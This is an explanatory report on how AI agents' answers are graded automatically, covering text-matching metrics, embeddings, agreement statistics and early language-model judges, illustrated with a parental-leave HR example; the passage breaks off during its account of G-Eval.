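# Grading AI agents' answers with language-model judges: how it works, how accurate it is and how its errors are corrected

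## What a grader does and the two ways it can be wrong

Automated grading uses a program to score an AI agent's answers, without a person reading each one. An agent is a language-model system that answers requests using documents and tools, and may also change data. For example, it can look up a leave policy, search a mailbox or process a refund. Teams grade an agent before they release it, and again when they change its instructions, documents or underlying model. The results help decide whether the agent is ready for more users, so it matters how often the grading is wrong.

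A grader is any procedure that gives an answer a score or a pass/fail verdict. It can be a few lines of code that compare two texts, or a language model that reads the answer and follows written instructions. A language model used this way is called a judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". But it also advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

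A grader works through test cases. A test case is either one question for the agent, with or without an expected answer written in advance for comparison, or a whole conversation. In an example from Microsoft, whose Copilot Studio lets companies build and grade their own agents, the question is about business hours and the expected answer is nine to five, Monday to Friday. A group of test cases is called a test set, and the pass rate is the share of them that the grader passes.

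### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test pairs an input with its one correct output. For example, a payroll function given a salary and a tax code must return a specific number, and any other number fails the test. The programmer can expect the same result every time the test runs.

An agent's task rarely has only one right output. Microsoft's *Agent Evaluation in Copilot Studio*, a handbook for people who build agents, gives the example of an employee asking an HR assistant whether unused leave can be carried into next year. Dozens of different sentences would answer that correctly, and a test that checks for one exact sentence would mark the others wrong.

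The agent also doesn't reliably produce the same sentence twice. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally draws each token at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, yet in practice its output can still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both answers are acceptable, but a test that compares text character by character would accept only one.

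The cause is rounding. A computer rounds as it adds, so the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic at that moment, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. When the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, though, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model. A team that rents its model from a provider cannot make that change itself.

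The variation is larger with agents because each step builds on the one before. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, at the usual default temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference came from the model. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. Yagubyan concludes that tests should check the tool calls and not the text. This is sensible for an agent that books meetings, but employees read and act on what an HR assistant writes, so something has to grade the text.

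The pass rate also varies between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, graded by automatic tests, and ran each of twelve set-ups ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove it. A team that edits its agent, reruns the test set once and sees a two-point gain therefore has little evidence that the edit helped. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends several attempts at each task. It also calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

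### One grading run

Microsoft's *Run tests and view results* describes the procedure in Copilot Studio, and other systems work similarly. The software sends each question to the agent through a user's account, because an agent may give different people access to different documents. It then collects the answers, applies the grader to each one, records a pass or a fail, and calculates the pass rate, which is 78% if 78 of 100 test cases pass. The team can also open a single case to see the agent's answer beside the expected one, the stated reason for the verdict and the resources the agent used. A transcript is a fuller record of one task, containing the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

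A run can apply more than one grader. In March 2026, *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* (Gilboa, 2026) listed built-in graders for exact match, keywords, text similarity, similarity of meaning and general quality, among others. The results appear as a table with a row for each test case and a column for each grader. Somebody then has to decide how to combine the graders' results. Anthropic describes two basic rules, requiring every grader to pass the answer or requiring a weighted total above a threshold, as well as mixtures of the two. The choice can matter a good deal. If two graders each pass 80 of the same 100 answers, the number that pass under the first rule could be anything from 60 to 80.

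This report uses one test case as an example from here on. A company's HR document contains this policy: "Employees with at least one year of service receive 16 weeks of paid parental leave. Requests are filed in the HR portal at least 30 days before the leave starts." An employee asks the agent, "How much leave do I get, and how do I apply?" The expected answer is "You get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service. Apply in the HR portal at least 30 days before it starts." Here are five answers the agent might give, each with a careful human reader's verdict.

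| | The agent's answer | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Once you have worked here for a year, you can take sixteen weeks off with pay. File the request in the HR portal thirty days or more ahead." | Good: the same facts in other words |
| B | "You get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service." | Bad: nothing on how to apply |
| C | "You get 26 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service. Apply in the HR portal at least 30 days before it starts." | Bad: wrong number |
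| D | "You get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service. Apply in the HR portal at least 30 days before it starts. Your manager must approve the dates." | Bad: the document does not mention approval |
| E | "The company cares about families and offers many benefits." | Bad: does not address the question |

The four bad answers fail on different criteria. E lacks relevance because it does not address the question. B lacks completeness because, although everything in it is true, it omits half of what the employee asked for. C and D lack groundedness because the source does not support what they say. D is harder to judge, since managers at this company may well approve leave dates, and a reader who knew that might accept the answer. Calling it bad depends on having already decided that the agent must keep to its documents. A team has to make such decisions before it can call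 any grader right or wrong. Anthropic suggests checking whether two experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on the case.

### False passes and false fails

Suppose the team uses a crude grader that passes any answer containing the characters "16 weeks". It correctly fails C and E. It also fails A, a good answer that spells out "sixteen", and passes B and D, which are bad. Failing a good answer is called a false fail, and passing a bad one is called a false pass. The pass rate is 40%, though only 20% of the answers are good.

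After a false pass, an employee may plan around leave that does not exist, while a false fail sends the team looking for a fault in an agent that works, or leads it to pick a worse agent because the better one scored badly. False fails can be very common in serious tests. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive framework. The framework accounts for some of that gain, so false fails don't explain all of it, but anyone relying on the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

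To measure how often a grader errs, a team takes a sample of answers, has people label each one good or bad, and compares those human labels with the grader's verdicts. The comparison fits in a two-by-two table. Here are invented figures for 100 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 72 | 8 (false fails) | 80 |
| Bad answers | 6 (false passes) | 14 | 20 |
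| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Some authors treat the bad answers as the ones to detect, so they swap the two names.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with these same two rates to show how grading errors affect the pass rate. In the table, the pass rate is 78%, slightly below the true 80%, because the grader wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes. If a weaker agent gives only 40 good answers in 100, the same grader passes 36 of the good ones and 18 of the 60 bad ones, for a pass rate of 54%. For this grader, the two errors cancel only when exactly 75% of the answers are good. The pass rate is too high below that level and too low above it. A team that knows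 both error rates can correct the pass rate.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right (86% in the table above), is a misleading substitute for the two rates when bad answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are bad. A grader that passes everything is right 980 times, so its accuracy is 98%. Its sensitivity is 100%, but its specificity is zero because it catches no bad answers. A grader that catches 16 of the 20 bad answers and wrongly fails 49 of the 980 good ones is more useful, but its accuracy is lower, at 94.7%.

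A common remedy is kappa, which measures the agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is the share of answers on which grader and human agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the two-by-two table, the observed agreement p_o is 0.86. Chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.80 for passes plus 0.22 × 0.20 for fails, or about 0.67, so kappa is about 0.58. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

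Kappa also has a weakness, since it depends on the share of answers that are bad. The grader that catches 16 of 20 bad answers has a kappa of 0.36 when 2% of answers are bad. If half were bad, its kappa would be 0.75 with the same two error rates. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of bad answers is reported with it.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, gives a case in which this affects the choice of judge. The researchers compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The stricter judge caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the more lenient one caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The lenient judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from these counts). Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy,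 the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which the stricter judge scores higher (81% against 75%).

Their argument for balanced accuracy concerns comparisons between models. The difference between two models measured with a judge is, on average, the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. That factor is 0.61 for the strict judge and 0.49 for the lenient one, so a true gap of ten points appears as about six points with the strict judge and about five with the lenient one. Balanced accuracy seems right for ranking models, but less clearly so for deciding whether to release an agent, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. The strict judge caught 16 more violations but raised 64 more false alarms, and whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a missed violation does and who has to read the extra flags.

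## Before language models: exact match, partial match and text similarity

The first automatic graders compared the text of an answer with the text of the expected answer. Researchers designed them for question-answering systems whose answers were a few words long, and many products still include them. They cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer the same verdict. But because they compare only wording, they can misgrade correct answers that use different words and wrong answers that use nearly the same ones.

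### Exact match

Exact match passes an answer only if it is identical to the expected one. Researchers usually normalise both texts first. This commonly means putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so that "The Gospel of Luke." matches "gospel of Luke".

The method suits tests in which the answer is a short piece of a given text. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of words in the passage, such as "graupel" or "19 October 1512", which they noted is easier to evaluate than free text. Two people may highlight slightly different stretches, so the researchers collected at least two extra answers for each question in the parts of the dataset reserved for testing, and a system gets credit for its best match with any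 of them. When they graded people's answers in the same way, only 77.0% matched exactly, but the average score for shared words was 86.8%, which means that many of the answers that failed still overlapped with an accepted one.

Copilot Studio's version is stricter. Microsoft's *Choose evaluation methods*, from the product's 2026 documentation, describes a comparison "character for character, word for word", in which any difference is a failure. On the parental-leave question, exact match fails all five answers, with or without normalisation, including A, which is a good paraphrase. To pass, an agent would have to produce the same 25 words in the same order, and the agents in Yagubyan's experiment rarely repeated even their own answers word for word.

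### Keywords and shared words

Partial match is less strict than exact match. In its simplest form, a team lists some keywords or phrases and the grader looks for them anywhere in the answer. An "any" rule requires at least one of them, while an "all" rule requires every one. Suppose the team testing the HR assistant lists "16 weeks", "HR portal" and "30 days". Under the any rule, A passes because it mentions the HR portal, but B, C and D pass as well. Under the all rule, C fails because it has "26 weeks", and B fails because it mentions neither the portal nor the deadline. A should pass but fails because it spells out both numbers. D passes because it contains all three phrases and the grader ignores the invented sentence about the manager.

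Regular expressions can remove some of the false fails. A regular expression is a pattern that can match several strings, such as both "16 weeks" and "sixteen weeks". With patterns like this for the two numbers, the all rule passes A but still fails B and C, and D remains a false pass. The patterns' writer also has to foresee every acceptable form, such as "112 days", which an agent might reasonably write.

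Word-overlap F1 needs no keywords. It ignores word order and counts the words that the two answers share. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trace its use in automatic grading to a 1999 question-answering system called Qanda. The score combines two fractions:

precision = shared words / words in the agent's answer

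recall = shared words / words in the expected answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the agent adds words, and recall falls when it leaves words out. If there are several expected answers, the agent's score is its highest F1 against any of them.

After articles are removed, the expected answer to the leave question has 24 words and answer A has 25. They share seven: "you", "year", "weeks", "in", "HR", "portal" and "days". Precision is therefore 7/25, recall is 7/24 and F1 is 0.29. Answer C has 24 words and differs from the expected answer in one word, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 23/24, or 0.96. The table gives the results for all five answers.

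| | Human verdict | Exact match | Any keyword | All keywords | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | Good | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.29 |
| B (half the answer) | Bad | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.70 |
| C (wrong number) | Bad | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.96 |
| D (invented approval) | Bad | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.91 |
| E (off the subject) | Bad | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.00 |

F1 gives the number "16" no more weight than the word "of". Three of the bad answers (B, C and D) score higher than A, the only good one, so any pass mark low enough to pass A also passes those three.

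Researchers in machine translation introduced a related measure, BLEU, in 2002, and ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU is a form of precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually for runs of one to four words, and it penalises very short candidates. Basic ROUGE is a form of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. Matching longer runs takes word order into account but also lowers the scores of paraphrases. Of the 23 word pairs in the expected answer about leave, C contains 21 and A contains two.

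In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". With long free-form answers, the scores can fall close to zero. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared four open models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with reference summaries, and BLEU for single words ranged from 0.57% to 7.58%. These scores show that the models and the references used different words, but not how many of the answers were right.

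### How many good answers matching fails

Bulian and colleagues at Google measured how often exact match rejects good answers on SQuAD. They took answers from several question-answering models, discarded those that exactly matched an expected answer, and showed the rest to human raters along with the question, the Wikipedia passage and the expected answer. The raters decided whether the model's answer could replace the expected one without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Across 23,260 ratings of 17,655 answer pairs, they judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, although exact match had marked all of these model answers wrong.

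The pairs include wrong answers that score high and correct answers that score zero. One question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between two classes of computing problems, NP and co-NP. The expected answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", but the wrong answer "P is not equal to NP" has an F1 of 0.84. Another question asks whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university, and "He never graduated from the university" scores zero against "no". "0.5–1.4 m" also scores zero against "50–140 cm", the same length in different units.

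The ratings do not support using F1 to measure how correct an answer is. Among answers that scored above zero, the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers was similar across the range of scores, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 was about as likely to be acceptable as one with 0.3.

F1 scores also rise with the number of expected answers per question. Luke, the strongest model in the comparison, averaged an F1 of 87.3% with one expected answer per question and 95.0% with all the available ones, about three per question. People judged 96.8% of its answers correct. A team that writes only one expected answer for each test case will underestimate its agent by more than published SQuAD scores suggest.

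SQuAD systems copy their answers from a passage, which limits how much the wording can vary. Language models write their own sentences, and matching errors are much larger for their answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 systems on 301 factual questions from a popular benchmark. Two people, who could use a search engine, judged each of the 1,490 distinct answers, and a third decided the 202 cases on which they disagreed.

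InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With 64 sample questions and answers in its instructions, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgement. The samples probably taught it to keep its answers short, which makes an exact match more likely. For DPR, an older system that extracts its answers from documents, the exact-match and human scores differed by only 13 points.

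Because the errors differ so much between systems, they also change the ranking. InstructGPT with the samples ranked second from last by exact match but first by human judgement. Across all 12 systems, the rank correlation with human judgement (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1.

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 good answers that exact match had marked wrong. About half (50.3%) gave the expected answer in different words. This group includes answers that contain the expected text inside a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the benchmark has "1995". Another 20.6% answered questions that call for a list or have many possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the expected answer, for example "July 4, 1960" and "1960". About 14% were marked wrong because of faults in the benchmark,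 either an ambiguous question or a wrong expected answer. No grader that relies on the expected answer can be trusted on those cases, so a team should reread its expected answers before concluding that the agent was wrong.

Regular expressions did better. On 444 older questions whose expected answers are written as regular expressions, pattern matching ranked seven systems in the same order as human judges did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT. It still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

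### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Counting shared words gives no credit for "sixteen" where the expected answer has "16". Embeddings address this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors A and B:

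cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors' matching entries and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. The cosine can be between −1 and 1, although *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on the automated grading of students' answers, notes that it normally falls between 0 and 1 for text embeddings.

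A grader can embed each answer as a whole and calculate the cosine between the two vectors, or it can compare the answers token by token, as BERTScore does. BERTScore uses BERT, an early language model from Google, to compute a vector for every token in both texts, based on the token and the words around it. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. The average similarity over the expected answer's tokens is the recall, the average over the agent's tokens is the precision, and F1 combines them as before. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgements better than BLEU and other existing measures.

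This should help the paraphrase A, since "file" is close to "apply" and "sixteen" to "16". It also helps the wrong answer C, because all but one of C's words have an identical match in an almost identical sentence. Even if "26" and "16" had a similarity of zero, the average would still be around 0.96, and in practice their similarity is higher because both are numbers in the same position. Zhang and colleagues offer an option to give rare words more weight, which would reduce the problem a little.

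Comparing embeddings of whole answers can also miss a wrong number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. The correct answer's embedding should have the higher cosine similarity to the question's embedding. Over all models and number formats, it did 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models reached 56%. Deng and colleagues think the cause is training that rewards overall similarity between sentences or paragraphs and neglects details such as numbers.

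Their test is harder than grading, because a model has to recognize that 20 is more than 15, while a grader only has to detect that two numbers differ. Experiments closer to grading have also had poor results. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) used a language model to replace the correct fact in an answer with a plausible wrong one while keeping the style and structure. A general-purpose embedding model gave the original and altered answers an average cosine similarity of 0.91, though this figure is hard to interpret without the average for correct paraphrases. *MOLDCAST* (2026) makes that comparison for a single example. Changing 1,400 to 1,200 in "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010" produces a sentence at least as similar to the original as a correct paraphrase is.

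Text similarity can also handle negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and mean nearly the same thing. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is only one pair of sentences and one embedding model, but it shows that a grader based on cosine similarity can score a contradiction above a near-copy.

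Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more general objection. They study simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Each user and each item has a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of every item's vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every user's vector by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but the two items become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. One common way of training these models leaves this scaling undetermined, so the cosines are arbitrary. For one permitted scaling of a full-size model, the cosine between any two different items is exactly zero.

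Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that the cosines between items changed greatly with the choice of scaling. A second training method left no choice of scaling, but they leave open whether its cosines are the best measure of similarity.

The proof covers only linear models, which limits how far it applies to text graders. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them. One of their remedies is to train the model on cosine similarity from the start, and *Focusing on Students, not Machines* treats such training as a requirement for using the cosine to measure meaning. For a text embedding model trained that way, it seems too strong to call the cosines arbitrary. The argument is still a good reason not to read much into a particular value, since a cosine of 0.8 from one model may not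 mean the same as 0.8 from another.

### Choosing a pass threshold

To turn a similarity score into a pass or fail, someone must choose the lowest score that passes. In Copilot Studio, the text-similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and the team sets the pass score. The strictness of a pass score such as 0.8 depends on the embedding model.

Zhang and colleagues found that raw BERTScores fall in a narrow part of their theoretical range. To make the scores easier to read, they scored a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences for each language and model and used the average, b, as the new zero. A raw score R becomes (R − b) / (1 − b). If random pairs averaged 0.85, for instance, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67, and a raw threshold of 0.8 would pass many answers unrelated to the question. The conversion keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't correct cases where a bad answer scored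 higher than a good one.

Newer embedding models have the same difficulty. *Focus On Facts* (2026) presents a model trained to ignore style and respond to changed facts. The model gives many pairs of texts a high cosine similarity, including some unrelated ones, and the paper warns that raw values are not comparable between models. The paper also lists as a drawback that the model lowers the score when an answer omits facts, but this would help a team that wants to catch incomplete answers like B.

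A safer way to set a threshold is to compare the scores with human labels and count the false passes and false fails at each possible threshold. Bulian and colleagues compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with one tuned on their training data. Tuning raised the accuracy of word-overlap F1 on their test pairs from 76% to 83%, but raised BERTScore's only from 70% to 71%. BERTScore's success with translations evidently did not carry over to short factual answers. BEM, a version of BERT that the same team trained on the human ratings to decide whether two answers are equivalent, reached 90%.

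If a score ranks bad answers above good ones, no threshold can fully separate them. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six F1 thresholds, from 0.3 to 0.8, and measured how well the resulting verdicts correlated with human ones. The correlation was highest at a threshold of 0.3, at 0.45, and fell to 0.24 at a threshold of 0.8. Raising the threshold made the grader worse because it failed more good answers that were worded differently from the reference answer.

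### Comparisons with model judges, 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues also compared these graders with language-model judges. They gave eight language models questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, and people labelled 1,288 of the answers. On average, exact-match verdicts correlated with the human labels at 0.22, and verdicts from F1 with a threshold of 0.5 correlated at 0.40. The weakest of three judges reached 0.65 and the best, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85. One of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches in the labelled sample. A typical mismatch was "93.5%" where the dataset had "93.5".

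On DROP, one of the four datasets, another model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.1% under exact match. Its score rose to 60.6% after the best judge reviewed the answers that exact match had rejected. Using a judge only for answers that fail exact match is also sensible in general, since it saves the cost of judging answers that are already identical to the expected one.

Language-model judges also matched human grading better than text measures did in recent tests on speech and lists. *VākQA* (2026) tests spoken question answering in Telugu. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, while exact match, F1 and an embedding-based measure were all below 0.5. *ListQA* (2026) covers list questions, which produced many false fails in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. A judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, with a kappa of 0.793, and a threshold on ROUGE agreed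 with them less often.

The gap narrows when answers are short and have a standard form. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, most text-matching measures ranked systems almost as people did on the text-only questions. The paper attributes this to the large share of names among the answers. Language-model judges were still better at deciding whether an individual answer was right, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. Matching may be enough for a team that only wants to know which of two agents is better at recalling names, but it is less suitable for finding which answers need fixing.

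Mathematics has its own rule-based checkers, which treat different ways of writing the same number or formula as equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that two of them made essentially no false passes on four sets of problems and passed between 78% and 95% of the correct answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects besides mathematics, a rule-based checker passed only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, while a model-based checker passed 78.7%. The rule-based checker had the most trouble with lists and free text. Because this comparison includes only answers that Gemini had accepted, a checker that passed everything would have scored 100%. The comparison is good evidence that rules produce many false fails outside mathematics, but it doesn't show which checker passes more wrong answers.

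### What these graders are still good for

Copilot Studio has kept all three types. The public preview of its evaluation feature, announced in 2025, offered exact match, partial match and similarity, so teams could choose between strict keyword matches and matches based on meaning. Partial match passed an answer that contained some of the expected words or phrases. In the 2026 documentation, the corresponding grader is called keyword match, and the team chooses whether an answer must contain any or all of the keywords. Similarity is now called text similarity and still uses the cosine, and exact match is unchanged. However, a new test set starts with a language model that scores general quality, and the team must add the text-based graders.

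Microsoft recommends exact match for numbers, codes and fixed phrases, and the evidence supports this, with some conditions. An order number or error code has only one correct form, so a near miss is wrong. But the agent must return the code alone, because a full sentence containing it will fail. Numbers also need an agreed format and, for measurements, a tolerance, or the grader will reject "93.5%" and the rounded results that caused problems on CORE-Bench. The same kind of comparison works for agents that change data. For example, a program can check the stored refund amount instead of the agent's description of it.

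Keyword match is the better choice when a required phrase, such as a legal notice, an emergency telephone number or the official name of a form, may appear inside a longer answer. A company that must use certain wording wants paraphrases to fail, so the method's strictness is useful here, though it is a fault in other cases. Keyword match is also a simple second check on important facts. If the team had required "16 weeks" in addition to a passing similarity score, the wrong answer C would have failed. The team would then have to make sure that its agent writes numbers as digits, or accept both "16" and "sixteen". A match also doesn't guarantee that the sentence around the phrase is right, since "You do not get 16 weeks" contains it too.

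The case for text similarity as a pass/fail grader is weaker. Microsoft recommends it when a correct answer can take several forms but must convey the overall meaning. It probably rejects off-topic answers like E. But the studies of changed numbers and negated sentences show that it can miss a reversal of meaning, so a team should not use it alone where one wrong detail makes the answer bad.

Text similarity is more dependable for choosing which texts to check closely. *CaseFacts* (2026), a project on checking legal claims, sampled pairs of claims at different levels of similarity and had a language model look for contradictions. Most contradictions were between claims with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 or more, so the project could limit the expensive checking to those pairs. The same result means that a grader that treats high similarity as a sign of a correct answer could accept answers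 that contradict the reference.

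## 2023: language models start to grade

Graders that compare wording often fail good paraphrases and pass answers with one wrong number. In 2023 researchers began to use language models as judges instead. The early studies relied mainly on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year.

### The judge's prompt and its output

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt, the text that the model receives. The grading program has a template containing the instructions, the criteria, the scale and the required form of the verdict. For each test case it fills in the question and the agent's answer, and sometimes an expected answer or source documents. For the parental-leave question, a short prompt could be:

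> You are grading an HR assistant. Compare its answer with the expected answer. Pass it if it gives the same facts, even in different words. Fail it if it omits a fact, changes one or adds a requirement. Explain your decision in one or two sentences, then write "Verdict: pass" or "Verdict: fail" on the last line.
>
> Question: How much leave do I get, and how do I apply?
>
> Expected answer: You get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after one year of service. Apply in the HR portal at least 30 days before it starts.
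>
> Answer to grade: Once you have worked here for a year, you can take sixteen weeks off with pay. File the request in the HR portal thirty days or more ahead.

The program sends this text to the model, takes the verdict from the last line of the reply and stores the explanation as the reason. A judge that follows the instructions will pass A, the answer shown here, and fail the other four. D fails only because the prompt mentions added requirements. Without those words, the prompt wouldn't specify whether the invented sentence about the manager matters, and the verdict might not be the same every time.

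The explanation comes first because each token that a model writes depends on the text before it. An explanation written after the verdict can't influence it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used this order in the prompts for its experiments. One prompt requires a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so a program can find the number. In one test, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 used the wrong format in 1% to 4% of replies, while GPT-4 made no such mistakes. Grading programs now commonly require a fixed data structure and prompt the model again if its reply doesn't fit.

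### One answer, two answers or an expected answer

Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use a judge. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a label. This takes little compute and shows whether an answer meets a fixed standard. However, the judge may miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift if the team changes the judge model.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is useful for choosing between two versions of an agent, but the better answer may still be bad. A judge should prefer answer B, which leaves out how to apply, to answer E, which ignores the question, though neither should pass. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 15 with six agents to 190 with twenty.

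In reference-guided grading, the prompt includes a correct answer, as in the example above. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers from two weak models in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6. Having it solve each problem separately, then adding that solution to the judge's prompt as the reference, reduced it to 3.

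One of their examples shows why the separate solution helps. A customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90, and one of the answers gives the total as $295. As a judge, GPT-4 listed the three prices correctly but added them up to $295 and marked that answer correct. When it got only the question, it gave the right total, $280, so the wrong answer in the prompt had apparently influenced its arithmetic. A reference reduces this problem, but a judge that relies on one can repeat the reference's mistakes. The faulty expected answers that Kamalloo and colleagues found would therefore mislead a judge as well.

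Copilot Studio's "compare meaning" grader checks an answer against an expected one. Microsoft says it compares the ideas rather than the exact wording. The grader scores each answer out of 100, and the default pass score is 50. A test case with no expected answer is marked "Invalid". In its description of the method, Microsoft doesn't explain how the score is calculated or what kind of answer would get 50. Answer B covers one of the two things the employee asked about, so it could plausibly score around 50 and pass. A team that can't accept half-answers should test the grader on answers it has already labelled, and may need to raise the pass score.

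The product also has a general-quality grader that needs no expected answer, and custom graders that use the team's own instructions and labels.

### G-Eval and finer scores

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), one of the first detailed methods for judging a single answer. GPT-4 rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on one quality at a time, such as coherence. The researchers described the task and defined the quality, and the model then wrote its own grading steps, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them in a logical order. The final prompt combined all of this with the article and the summary, and ended with a form where the model filled in the score.

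The researchers noticed that models nearly always gave whole numbers, and on some tasks gave the same one, such as 3, most of the time. Many summaries therefore tied. To separate them, they multiplied each possible score by the probability that the model would give it and added up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

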